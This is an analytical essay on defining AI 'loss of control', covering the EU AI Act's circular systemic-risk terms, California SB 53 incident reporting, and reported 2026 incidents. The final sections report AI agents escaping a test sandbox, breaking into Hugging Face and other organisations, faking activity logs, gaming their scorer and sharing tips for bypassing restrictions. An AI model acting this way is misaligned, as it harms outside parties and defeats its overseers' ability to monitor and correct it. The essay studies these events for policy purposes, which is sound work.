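Second, Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In their example, the Titanic's crew could have lost control of four flooded compartments and still kept the ship afloat, but they lost the ship because five flooded. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, so the company would have kept control of its most important goal. In a long blackout, the power company might lose control of a district's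 supply while a household with candles and tinned food could still control its evening meal. A government whose housing policy fails has lost control of that policy's target, but it still controls housing policy at a higher level if it can notice the failure and try something else.

This is a good answer to the charge that the account makes everything equally serious. "The power cut was a loss of control" is incomplete until someone adds whose control was lost and over what. But the answer doesn't set a threshold. Chin and colleagues leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so a law that used their definition would have to specify the people, the goals and the required reliability. Otherwise it would cover the power cut and the discount as well as human extinction.

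Another problem with leaving the standard to whoever sets the goal is that people could keep control by wanting less. Suppose the city's residents live on AI-managed rations for so long that they stop hoping for any choice of food and only want to make the rations last the week. They might reliably achieve that. Chin and colleagues partly answer this by counting it as a failure of control when a good goal is replaced with one that undermines a person's higher-level goals. Their answer works as long as the residents still have some higher-level goal that the rations frustrate. If those goals have shrunk too, then by this definition they have lost no control. A government worried about gradual disempowerment would do better to list in advance what people must remain able to decide and provide for themselves, and check the list every few years.

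### Was there any control to lose?

Some critics object that humanity can't lose control because it never had it, a view Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021). They also discuss a related argument by Watson and Brezovec (2025) that politics and public debate behave more like turbulent ecologies than machines. On this view, outsiders can disturb such a system but can't command it, and the idea of controlling it is a "fantasy". Watson and Brezovec instead recommend "attunement", which involves observing how a system works and shaping its conditions.

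Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping its conditions so that it tends towards a desired outcome is very close to what they mean by control. A delivery company, for example, doesn't steer its drivers' trucks, but it sets routes and bonuses, and most parcels arrive. Chin and colleagues agree that nobody has absolute control, since any control loop can fail and no system can cope with every disturbance. But there is a real difference between a company that delivers most of its parcels and one that doesn't, and people need a word for what the second company lacks.

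The reply is convincing for companies, cities and governments, but less convincing for humanity as a whole, which has no institution that sets its goals. Chin and colleagues allow for loose entities whose goals observers infer from what their members do, and countries have achieved some goals they pursued together, such as eradicating smallpox. But the world has also missed many goals that nearly every government endorsed. The objection therefore has some force against writers who describe humanity as steering its future until AI takes over.

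This argument is much weaker against the claim that AI could reduce the control people do have. But to show that people are losing influence over the economy or the state, someone has to estimate how much influence people had before, which may have been less than they thought. Kulveit and colleagues propose estimating human disempowerment, among other measures.

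## When is a definition circular?

A definition is circular if nobody can apply it without already knowing what the term applies to. One way to avoid this when defining loss of control is to define control first, as Chin and colleagues do. People also use "circular" more loosely for definitions that repeat a word, groups of terms that refer to each other, standards that change, and tests that confirm what their designers already believed. Most of these can still be applied, though not always with useful results.

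### Repeating the word

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control". This definition repeats the word "control" without explaining it, but it isn't strictly circular, because a reader can learn what control is from another source. A doctor can similarly define memory loss as being unable to remember things, which is informative to anyone who knows what remembering is.

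An investigator can still apply the definition to clear cases, such as a model that runs on thousands of servers and that nobody can stop or direct. In disputed cases, such as the benefits office, the result depends on what the investigator means by "control".

### The EU's loop

The European Union's AI Act has a more complicated problem. It imposes extra risk-management duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and three provisions determine which models are in that class. The wording of the definitions comes from the European Commission's *Article 3*, and the classification rule comes from its *Article 51*, which shows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

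1. **Systemic risk** is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on a model.
2. **High-impact capabilities** are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".
3. **A model with systemic risk** is one that has high-impact capabilities, according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The Commission can also add a model by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

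So far the definitions end at "the most advanced" models, but the choice of tests makes them circular. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, a copy of an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, tests for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk, among other things. Suppose an official is deciding whether to use a chemistry test. The test is appropriate if it predicts a systemic risk, such as chemical attacks. But chemical attacks are a systemic risk only if they are specific to high-impact capabilities, and the official doesn't yet know whether skill at chemistry is one of those capabilities.

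The main condition in Article 51 also omits any test of whether a model could hurt anyone. Its definition of "high-impact" only compares models with each other, though the term sounds like a measure of harm. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*, warns that "high-impact" and "significant impact" could confuse readers about where a risk comes from and how far its effects reach.

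Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that high-impact capabilities can't be enough on their own. Otherwise, an advanced model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky. On their reading, the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it. This brings harm back in, but it makes the result depend on the word "specific", which they say has three possible meanings:

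- The whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude many serious risks, because older models pose them too.
- The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models.
- The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if others share it. This could include false statements from any model that writes text.

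Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader definition, but they conclude that the second meaning fits the Act best. Oddly, under that meaning, if an old model and a new one helped terrorists equally well, the risk wouldn't be systemic, however large it was.

### Counting computation

The Act partly avoids this circularity by using a numerical threshold. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used a total of more than 10^25 computing operations, which a developer can calculate without judging risk. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of text, it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold.

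Developers can also work out before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they allocate computing resources in advance, according to Recital 112 (in the copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Once they know, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

The loop returns if a developer contests the result. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer can argue that a model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk even though it has high-impact capabilities. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Freshfields, describes a different argument, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, says the developer bears the burden of rebutting the presumption. Both arguments depend on the terms in the loop. The Commission's power to add models below the threshold also depends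 on those terms. It considers criteria such as autonomy and number of users, but Samuel Carey (2025) notes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act doesn't explain how to weigh them.

A threshold on training computation misclassifies some models, much as an age limit misclassifies some pilots. Carey points out that a model below the threshold could pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while a larger model might pose none. Developers can also make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers questions, which may reduce how much they need for training.

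The threshold is also becoming outdated, though the July text keeps it at 10^25. Carey put the number of models above it at about 25 in 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note in which the Commission made a review of the threshold a priority but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments.

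Changing the threshold wouldn't bring in models that aren't "general-purpose", since the EU AI Act allows only general-purpose models to be classed as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, which include making weapons easier to develop. But it finds the Act ambiguous about whether biological models are general-purpose.

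Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk separately from the class of developers who have duties. The EU's Digital Services Act does something similar for online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess a list of risks, and nobody first has to decide whether it poses a systemic risk. The AI Act could likewise use its threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute as a practical limit on which developers have duties, without implying that only the most advanced models can pose systemic risks.

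### A standard that moves

Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities "recursive" because it covers capabilities "higher than what they are now". This slightly overstates the problem, because a capability only has to match the best available. The definition isn't circular, because a tester can rank models without knowing which ones have high-impact capabilities, just as anyone can find the tallest person in a room without first deciding who is tall.

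The definition lacks a fixed meaning. Suppose a model gets the best score on every test in January, but five rivals are far ahead of it by December. The model can do everything it could do before, and the same people use it, yet it no longer has high-impact capabilities under the definition. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". They add that if progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. The definition also sets no minimum level of capability, so if every AI model were harmless, the best of them would still have high-impact capabilities.

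The Commission could apply this definition on a given day if it had test results for all the leading models. A developer would find it harder to apply, because the answer depends on its competitors' models as well as its own. A standard that changes as the leading models improve is still a sensible way to decide which models to watch, because new dangers will often appear first in the most capable ones and nobody has to amend the law after each release. It is less suitable for a legal duty that a company has to plan for.

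The compute presumption sets a fixed standard, because the amount of computation used to train a model doesn't change when better models appear. But the presumption becomes less plausible as more models cross the threshold, since the fortieth-best model probably doesn't match the most advanced. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". If the Commission raises it, the presumption will stop applying to some older models even though they haven't become any safer.

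### A test that confirms itself

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four "specified systemic risks": weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company's compliance staff can easily use this list to decide which risks to assess. The list becomes circular only if someone uses it as evidence that a risk is systemic. For example, someone might argue that harmful manipulation is a systemic risk because it is on the list, but the drafters put it there because they thought it was a systemic risk.

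Hacker and colleagues describe the Code's list of four systemic risks as a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who wanted equal attention for harms such as discrimination. Carey notes that more than a thousand people and organisations helped draft the Code, including the companies it covers, and he expects such a process to favour risks that developers can measure. Violations of fundamental rights aren't on the list, although companies must still consider them when they look for other systemic risks. If companies' reports then deal almost entirely with the four listed risks, they will reflect the Code's requirements and won't be evidence that those risks are the greatest.

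Research can have the same problem. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Uuk and colleagues, took some of its search terms from the AI Act's definition and examples, which include major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. It took the others from a small initial review of papers about large-scale harm. This is a reasonable way to fill in the Act's category, but citing the results as independent evidence that the Act chose the right examples would be circular. The eight traits that Uuk and colleagues later reviewed raise a similar problem, because they came from people who already expected them to lead to loss of control.

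Evidence collected without using the list would avoid this circularity. For example, investigators could record every serious accident involving AI, whatever caused it, and then check how many involved a listed risk or trait. If few did, the list would need to change.

### When terms can define each other

Terms that refer to each other can be harmless. It is hard to explain the king in chess without mentioning check, or check without mentioning the king, yet children learn both. The philosopher David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, showed how to define a group of terms like this without circularity. His method was for scientific theories that introduce several new terms at once, and it assumes that we already understand all the other words in the theory. It has three steps:

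1. State the theory that links the new terms.
2. Replace each new term with a variable, so that only familiar words remain.
3. Define the terms as names for the one set of things that makes the resulting statement true.

It could work like this for control, oversight and correction. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to trade shares and tells it never to hold more than $10 million of any one company. One program checks the agent's holdings every minute and, if any holding exceeds the limit, triggers a second program that sells the excess.

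| Theory | With variables | What fills the role at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control consists of oversight and correction, and keeps the agent within the bank's instructions. | X consists of Y and Z, and keeps the agent within the bank's instructions. | X is the two programs working together |
| Oversight detects departures from the instructions and triggers correction. | Y detects departures from the instructions and triggers Z. | Y is the program that checks holdings |
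| Correction ends the departures that oversight detects. | Z ends the departures that Y detects. | Z is the program that sells shares |

The sentences on the left would be little use to someone who didn't know any of the three terms. The middle column doesn't contain those terms, so an investigator can look round the bank for three things that fit. If T(X, Y, Z) stands for the three middle sentences joined by "and", Lewis's definition of oversight is:

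oversight = the y such that, for some x and z, T(X, Y, Z) is true if and only if X = x, Y = y and Z = z

Control, oversight and correction are the first, second and third members of the only trio that fits the theory.

The method doesn't require an advanced science of control. Lewis, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, applied it to common-sense psychology by treating everyday beliefs about the mind as a theory. Everyday beliefs about control could be treated the same way.

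### When nothing fits, or too much does

Suppose someone at the bank changes a setting so that the first program's alerts go to an inbox nobody reads. The program still detects departures but no longer triggers the second program, so no trio fits the theory. Lewis holds that none of the terms then names anything, just as "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed was released in burning, doesn't. This gives a useful account of losing control, which happens when a trio used to fit the theory and none does any longer.

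But the account is too strict if "detects departures" means detecting every departure. A program that missed one in a million wouldn't fit, and the bank would never have had control. Lewis allows for near misses by weakening the theory until something fits. For example, the bank could require oversight to detect 99% of departures, but someone would have to choose that figure.

A theory can also have too many candidates for what its terms name. Suppose the bank installs a second pair of programs from another supplier as a backup, and either pair would be enough by itself. Two trios now fit the theory. Lewis says the terms don't name anything in this case either, because choosing one trio would be arbitrary. Carnap's earlier method would have let the terms name one of the trios without specifying which.

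Lewis's answer makes sense if, as he argues, scientists can reasonably hope that only one set of things fits a good theory. It makes much less sense for safety, because engineers install backups on purpose, and a bank doesn't lose control by adding a backup. The simplest solution is to count *any* trio that fits as a form of control. This drops Lewis's requirement that each term name exactly one thing, but an investigator still doesn't have to know beforehand what control is.

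Adding conditions to the theory can also reduce the number of candidates, but Lewis points out that a stronger theory is more likely to fit nothing. If the bank's theory required a person to carry out the oversight, it would exclude both pairs of programs, and the bank would have no control.

The EU's circular definitions of "systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities" fit too many pairs of meanings. If we replace "systemic risk" with R and "high-impact capabilities" with C, we are left with two claims, that R is specific to C and that good tests for C predict R. R and C could then be chemical attacks and skill at chemistry, or mass fraud and skill at imitating people. The rest of the wording, such as "significant impact", rules out some pairs but leaves more than one. The compute presumption helps because it connects C to training compute, which people can calculate without knowing what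 R is.

Lewis's method also doesn't determine which sentences belong in the theory. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, calls this the main puzzle about such definitions. For example, someone might add to a theory of control that correction must work before serious harm occurs. If that sentence is part of the definition, a bank whose correction comes too late has no control, but if it is only a hope about control, the bank has control that works too slowly. A legislature can settle the question by writing the sentence into the law or leaving it out. Two researchers could follow Lewis's method correctly and still define control differently, but they could point to the sentence they disagree about.

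## Can a risk be defined by the outcome it is meant to prevent?

Defining a risk by its outcome avoids circularity, because an investigator can count injured people without knowing what "loss of control" means. But people usually define a risk so that they can prevent the outcome, and an outcome definition may not apply until prevention has failed.

### Finding out too late

Under the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, people have lost control of an AI system only if they have "no clear path to regaining control". Suppose a model has copied itself to servers in six countries. On the first day, engineers have a plan to remove it, so they seem to have a clear path. They cancel its passwords, block its network addresses and ask the hosting companies to wipe the servers, but each time a copy survives. After three weeks they run out of plans, and everyone agrees that they have lost control.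 Officials needed to know on the first day, when there were fewer copies to find, whether the engineers could regain control, but the engineers had to try their plan to learn that it would fail.

The 2026 edition's wording has the same difficulty, because the engineers can't be sure that regaining control is impossible until they have tried everything.

Nobody could confirm human extinction, because nobody would be left to do so. This means a forecasting question about whether AI will cause human extinction can only resolve as "no", so a forecaster who only wants a good score should answer 0% whatever they believe.

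### True by definition

If catastrophe is part of what "loss of control" means, the claim that loss of control is catastrophic is true by definition, and we learn nothing about AI from it. Apollo Research's grade of Strict loss of control, for example, includes only events that are as severe as possible, so we don't need evidence that such events would be terrible.

Such a definition can also hide how often a loss of control leads to disaster. Suppose 100 AI systems escape their operators and three of them cause disasters. If "loss of control" means escaping one's operators, then 3% of losses of control are disastrous, a figure an emergency planner can use. If the term covers only disasters, then only those three escapes count as losses of control, and the figure is 100% no matter how many other systems escaped.

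### Twenty deployments

Suppose companies deploy an AI system 20 times, and each deployment has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Someone who checked afterwards would probably find no disasters and might conclude that the deployments had been safe.

A much safer system, with a 0.1% chance of disaster each time, would have a 98% chance of 20 clean deployments. If we initially thought the 1% system and the 0.1% system were equally likely, a clean record should raise our confidence that we have the safer one only from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.82), or about 55%.

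| Chance of disaster per deployment | Chance that 20 deployments are all clean | Clean deployments needed to rule out a risk this high with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The deployments probably wouldn't be independent, since copies of one model share the same flaws. If all 20 would fail together or not at all, the chance of no disasters rises to 99%, but there is a 1% chance of 20 disasters at once.

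Judging by outcomes can lead to different verdicts on identical conduct. Suppose two companies release the same model with the same safeguards, and each company's copy attacks a different hospital's computers. The first attack fails because the hospital has just updated its software. The second hospital hasn't updated its software, and a patient dies. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether the second company is more to blame. But a regulator who wants to know which models are dangerous should draw the same conclusion from both attacks.

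### When prevention works

Good safeguards make the evidence problem worse. If a company catches every runaway agent before it hurts anyone, no cases meet an outcome definition. Researchers then have nothing to study, and the company's accountants may question how much it spends on safeguards.

A victim's safeguards can also make an incident less likely to meet a definition based on harm. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test. If Hugging Face had responded more slowly, the damage might have been greater and the incident would have been more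 likely to meet such a definition, even though the agents would have behaved the same way up to the point where they were actually stopped.

### What California makes companies report

California's SB 53 shows how these problems affect a real law. It requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Legislators narrowed three of the four categories of incident before the Act passed. The middle column below comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the July 2025 draft, and the last column comes from AGORA's copy of the Act.

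| Category | July 2025 draft | Act as passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or takes them without permission | No harm required | Must result in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm required | Harm required |
| Loss of control of a model | Must cause death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Must cause death or bodily injury |
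| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | No further condition | Must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A catastrophic risk here is a risk of harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the committee's September analysis, the narrowing limits some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

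The third category, loss of control, is reportable only if it hurts somebody, while the fourth, deception, is reportable even if it hurts nobody, as long as it shows that a catastrophe has become more likely. The invented cases in the table show the effect of this difference. They all involve frontier models, and the models deceive nobody unless the table mentions it.

| Case | Must the developer report it? |
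| --- | --- |
| A model ignores a stop command for five seconds, and the robot arm it controls breaks a technician's finger | Yes, if five seconds is long enough to count as loss of control |
| A model runs on outside servers for a month and nobody can remove it, but it hurts no one | No |
| The same, but the model also falsifies its logs so that its developer won't notice | Perhaps, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |
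| A model that nobody can stop destroys $900 million of property but injures no one | No, though the July draft would have covered it |
| Thieves steal a model's weights, and nobody has been injured so far | No, though the July draft would have covered it |

The broken finger is much less alarming than the month on outside servers. The Act also sets a shorter deadline, 24 hours, for a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But a loss of control isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, so a model that is out of control and about to injure its first victim doesn't trigger this deadline unless the incident falls into another category.

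SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", although the section that defines reportable incidents defines 12 other terms, including "property" and "model weight". The legislature's findings list loss of control with hacking and biological attacks as a source of catastrophic risk, which suggests that the term means something serious. The definition of catastrophic risk uses a different phrase, "evading the control" of a developer or user, and lawyers could argue about whether it means the same thing. If a court adopted the broad definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, an incident in which a model disobeyed an instruction and injured one person would count as loss of control. Under the Safety Report's definition, it would count only if people couldn't easily regain control.

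### The breach that didn't qualify

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the Hugging Face breach with these categories, which New York and Illinois have also adopted. Three of the four require actual harm above some level, and the breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss, so only the fourth could apply. It has three conditions:

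- **Deception.** The agents may have deceived OpenAI by using stolen information to pass its test. But Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **No test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED takes the Act to exclude this kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably still qualifies, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior".
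- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach was a long way from an event with mass casualties.

The state reached a firmer conclusion. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding makes the first condition much easier to meet, but it doesn't settle whether the third is met.

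This sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism. They argue that incident reports are meant to produce information, so a law shouldn't require a company to have established deception or increased risk before it reports. They also point out that if companies report only mass deaths and enormous losses, the government will learn little that it doesn't already know. This is a particular problem for SB 53 because, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, the Act is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy.

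The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This concern is reasonable because officials who received thousands of trivial reports might miss an important one. But a report needs only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena argue that a requirement this light can cover a wide range of incidents, and that legislators should keep narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. Loss of control or deception would then be enough to require a report, but companies would also have to report events that were unexpected or that revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking.

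Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument about timing in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". In September 2026, he asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reported that California published its recommendations for AI safety legislation on 18 November. Removing the injury requirement would make a definition of "loss of control" more important, because that requirement is currently the main thing that excludes minor malfunctions.

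### In defence of outcomes

Medicine and criminal law also name things by their bad outcomes. A heart attack involves damage to the heart, and murder requires a death. These terms are useful because outcomes are often easier to establish than dangers, and because people care about what happened. A family whose relative died in an AI accident would find it strange if the official record treated it like a near miss.

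But doctors and lawyers also have terms that apply before any harm occurs. Attempted murder is a crime even if the victim escapes unhurt, and doctors treat high blood pressure before it leads to a heart attack. SB 53 has no equivalent category for a loss of control that hasn't yet injured anyone. Doctors know that high blood pressure is dangerous because researchers have followed large numbers of patients and counted the heart attacks, but nobody can establish the warning signs of human extinction that way.

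A definition can also refer to the *risk* of an outcome without requiring the outcome to occur. If a "dangerous deployment" is one with at least a 1% chance of disaster, all 20 deployments in the earlier example qualify, even if nothing goes wrong. This fully answers the luck objection and in principle lets people act in time, but somebody has to estimate the chance. The table of deployments shows that ruling out a 1% risk with reasonable confidence would take 299 clean deployments, and a company wants to know before the first. SB 53's fourth category avoids requiring a disaster in this way, but leaves companies and officials to argue about what "materially increased" means.

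A third option is to define a hazardous state one step before the harm. Engineers who use STPA, the safety method that Barrett and colleagues applied to AI, do this when they treat a district with less than two days' food as a hazard, even if no one has gone hungry yet. OpenAI has proposed something similar for AI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if the target's defences stopped it. But the requirement is fitted closely to that attack, and it wouldn't cover a model that copied itself to rented servers without breaking into anything.

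It isn't obvious how early the defined state should come. Suppose one in 100 agents that escape a test environment breaks into another company, and one in 50 of those break-ins injures someone. A regulator who requires reports of break-ins will receive about 50 reports for each injury, while a regulator who requires reports of escapes will receive about 5,000. The earlier definition gives more warning but many more false alarms.

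The best argument for defining a risk by its outcome is that only the outcome explains why anyone cares about the risk. People worry when an agent connects to an unauthorised server because of what might follow, not because the connection is terrible in itself. Without some idea of the outcome, they couldn't decide which behaviours to watch for.

I think this is right, but it doesn't follow that the outcome has to be part of the test. Legislators set speed limits because fast cars kill people, yet a police officer only has to measure a car's speed. The deaths are a reason to have the limit, and to revise it if it proves too high or too low. An AI law could state in its preamble that it aims to prevent mass casualties, and then require reports of any model that runs for more than an hour outside its authorised machines. If the reports had little to do with serious danger, legislators could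 change the rule. Definitions based on harm would still be useful for compensating victims and for checking whether the rule works.

### Preventing harm or preventing catastrophe?

The field of AI safety raises a similar question, since people usually define it by the outcomes it tries to prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions of the field:

- **The Safety Conception.** AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, whatever the size of the harm.
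- **The Catastrophic Conception.** It is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems.
- **The Engineering Conception.** It applies the methods of safety engineering to AI.

The first two definitions refer to an outcome only as something researchers aim to prevent, so the objections about timing and luck don't apply to them. For example, research on stopping an AI-designed plague belongs to the field whether or not one ever occurs.

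Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked but often speak and act as if the Catastrophic Conception were true. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, first describes the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, then as particularly concerned with existential risks. Work on bias, privacy or misinformation aims to reduce harm from AI, but people often treat it as marginal to AI safety.

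They judge the definitions by two tests. A good definition should explain why typical AI safety projects belong to the same field, and it should help reduce harm from AI. On the first test, they point out that most technical work uses existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data, so it would be arbitrary to count research on only one of them as AI safety. The Engineering Conception would also exclude central work, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

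The Safety Conception still excludes research that isn't mainly about preventing harm, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people AI has already harmed, or on using AI to improve political representation. This research belongs to other fields.

For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects and consults experts based only on how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harm, and the third considers only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the first community would probably reduce harm the most, because the other two automatically rule out some good projects.

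This conclusion is nearly true by definition, because a community that always picks the best project can't do worse than one that picks the best from a shorter list. But adopting a broader definition of AI safety wouldn't make real funders choose that well, and a narrower field might do better if its members understood one problem thoroughly.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss the worry that the Safety Conception would give work on catastrophes less priority. They reply that this work would lose only its *automatic* priority. It would still come first if it would reduce harm more than other work, though they suspect that it wouldn't. They also give practical reasons to doubt the narrow definition. Researchers can test ideas much more easily on existing systems. Two groups might run similar experiments, but only the group already worried about future catastrophes would be likely to present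 its results as AI safety. A company could also advertise its concern about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of its current products.

Their reply depends on funders being able to judge merit fairly. Applicants seeking money for a project on biased hiring software can cite people who lost jobs, but a project on preventing an AI catastrophe has no past victims to cite, and never will if it succeeds. Funders who rely on documented harm will therefore tend to undervalue the second project, just as someone who looked at 20 clean deployments would tend to underestimate the danger. Giving catastrophes automatic priority would correct this bias but could easily overcorrect, because nobody knows how large the bias is. A funder could instead accept the broad definition of the field and reserve a fixed share of its budget for harms that haven't happened yet.

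## Do the AI incidents of 2026 count as loss of control?

Whether the AI incidents of 2026 count as loss of control depends on the definition. The best documented incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, qualifies under some definitions but not others, even where nobody disputes the facts.

### Four incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and ran the models as agents in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers, gained administrator-level access to some systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

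METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and these agents were trying to trick the program that scored them. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

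Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI didn't start investigating until 19 July, when an alert showed unusual activity in its own research systems, where agents had also gained administrator access. It stopped the test and linked the test to the attack the next day. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, though on 29 July it found one more version running. Nobody was injured, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

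Anthropic's case became public on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three Anthropic models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after their incidents and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

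Much less is publicly known about an incident in Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions only that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. It doesn't describe the agent's instructions, what happened to the files or how the incident ended.

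The fourth incident did the least visible damage. In the spring, thousands of OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German website for programmers, and left about 18,000 messages there. The agents swapped answers to test questions and tips for getting past restrictions, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Outside researchers discovered the activity, which lasted two months.

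### Six tests

The table applies six definitions to the four incidents. "Open" means the definition's wording allows more than one answer or important facts are missing.

| Test | Hugging Face | Australian portal | Anthropic's three breaches | German wiki |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code: people can't reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model | Open. Yes if losing one ability is enough, because the agents went far beyond their task; no if people must lose all three | Open. The agent's instructions are missing | Open. If the faulty setup gave the models real targets, they may have followed their instructions | Open. Yes if losing one ability is enough, because the agents defied instructions |
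| 2026 Safety Report: regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No. OpenAI shut the models down within days of noticing | Open. Nothing suggests difficulty, but facts are missing | Probably not. Nothing suggests that Anthropic struggled to stop them | Probably not. Nothing suggests that OpenAI struggled to stop them |
| Hawley–Blumenthal list: any of seven behaviours | Yes. The agents broke rules and got round controls | Yes, if nobody had authorised access to the files | Yes. The models operated beyond their intended scope | Yes. The agents defied instructions |
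| Apollo's grades: loss of control starts at Bounded, about $1.4 billion | Probably a Deviation, so no. No known loss comes close | Probably a Deviation, but the cost is unknown | Probably a Deviation, but the cost is unknown | Deviation, so no. Nobody has shown measurable harm |
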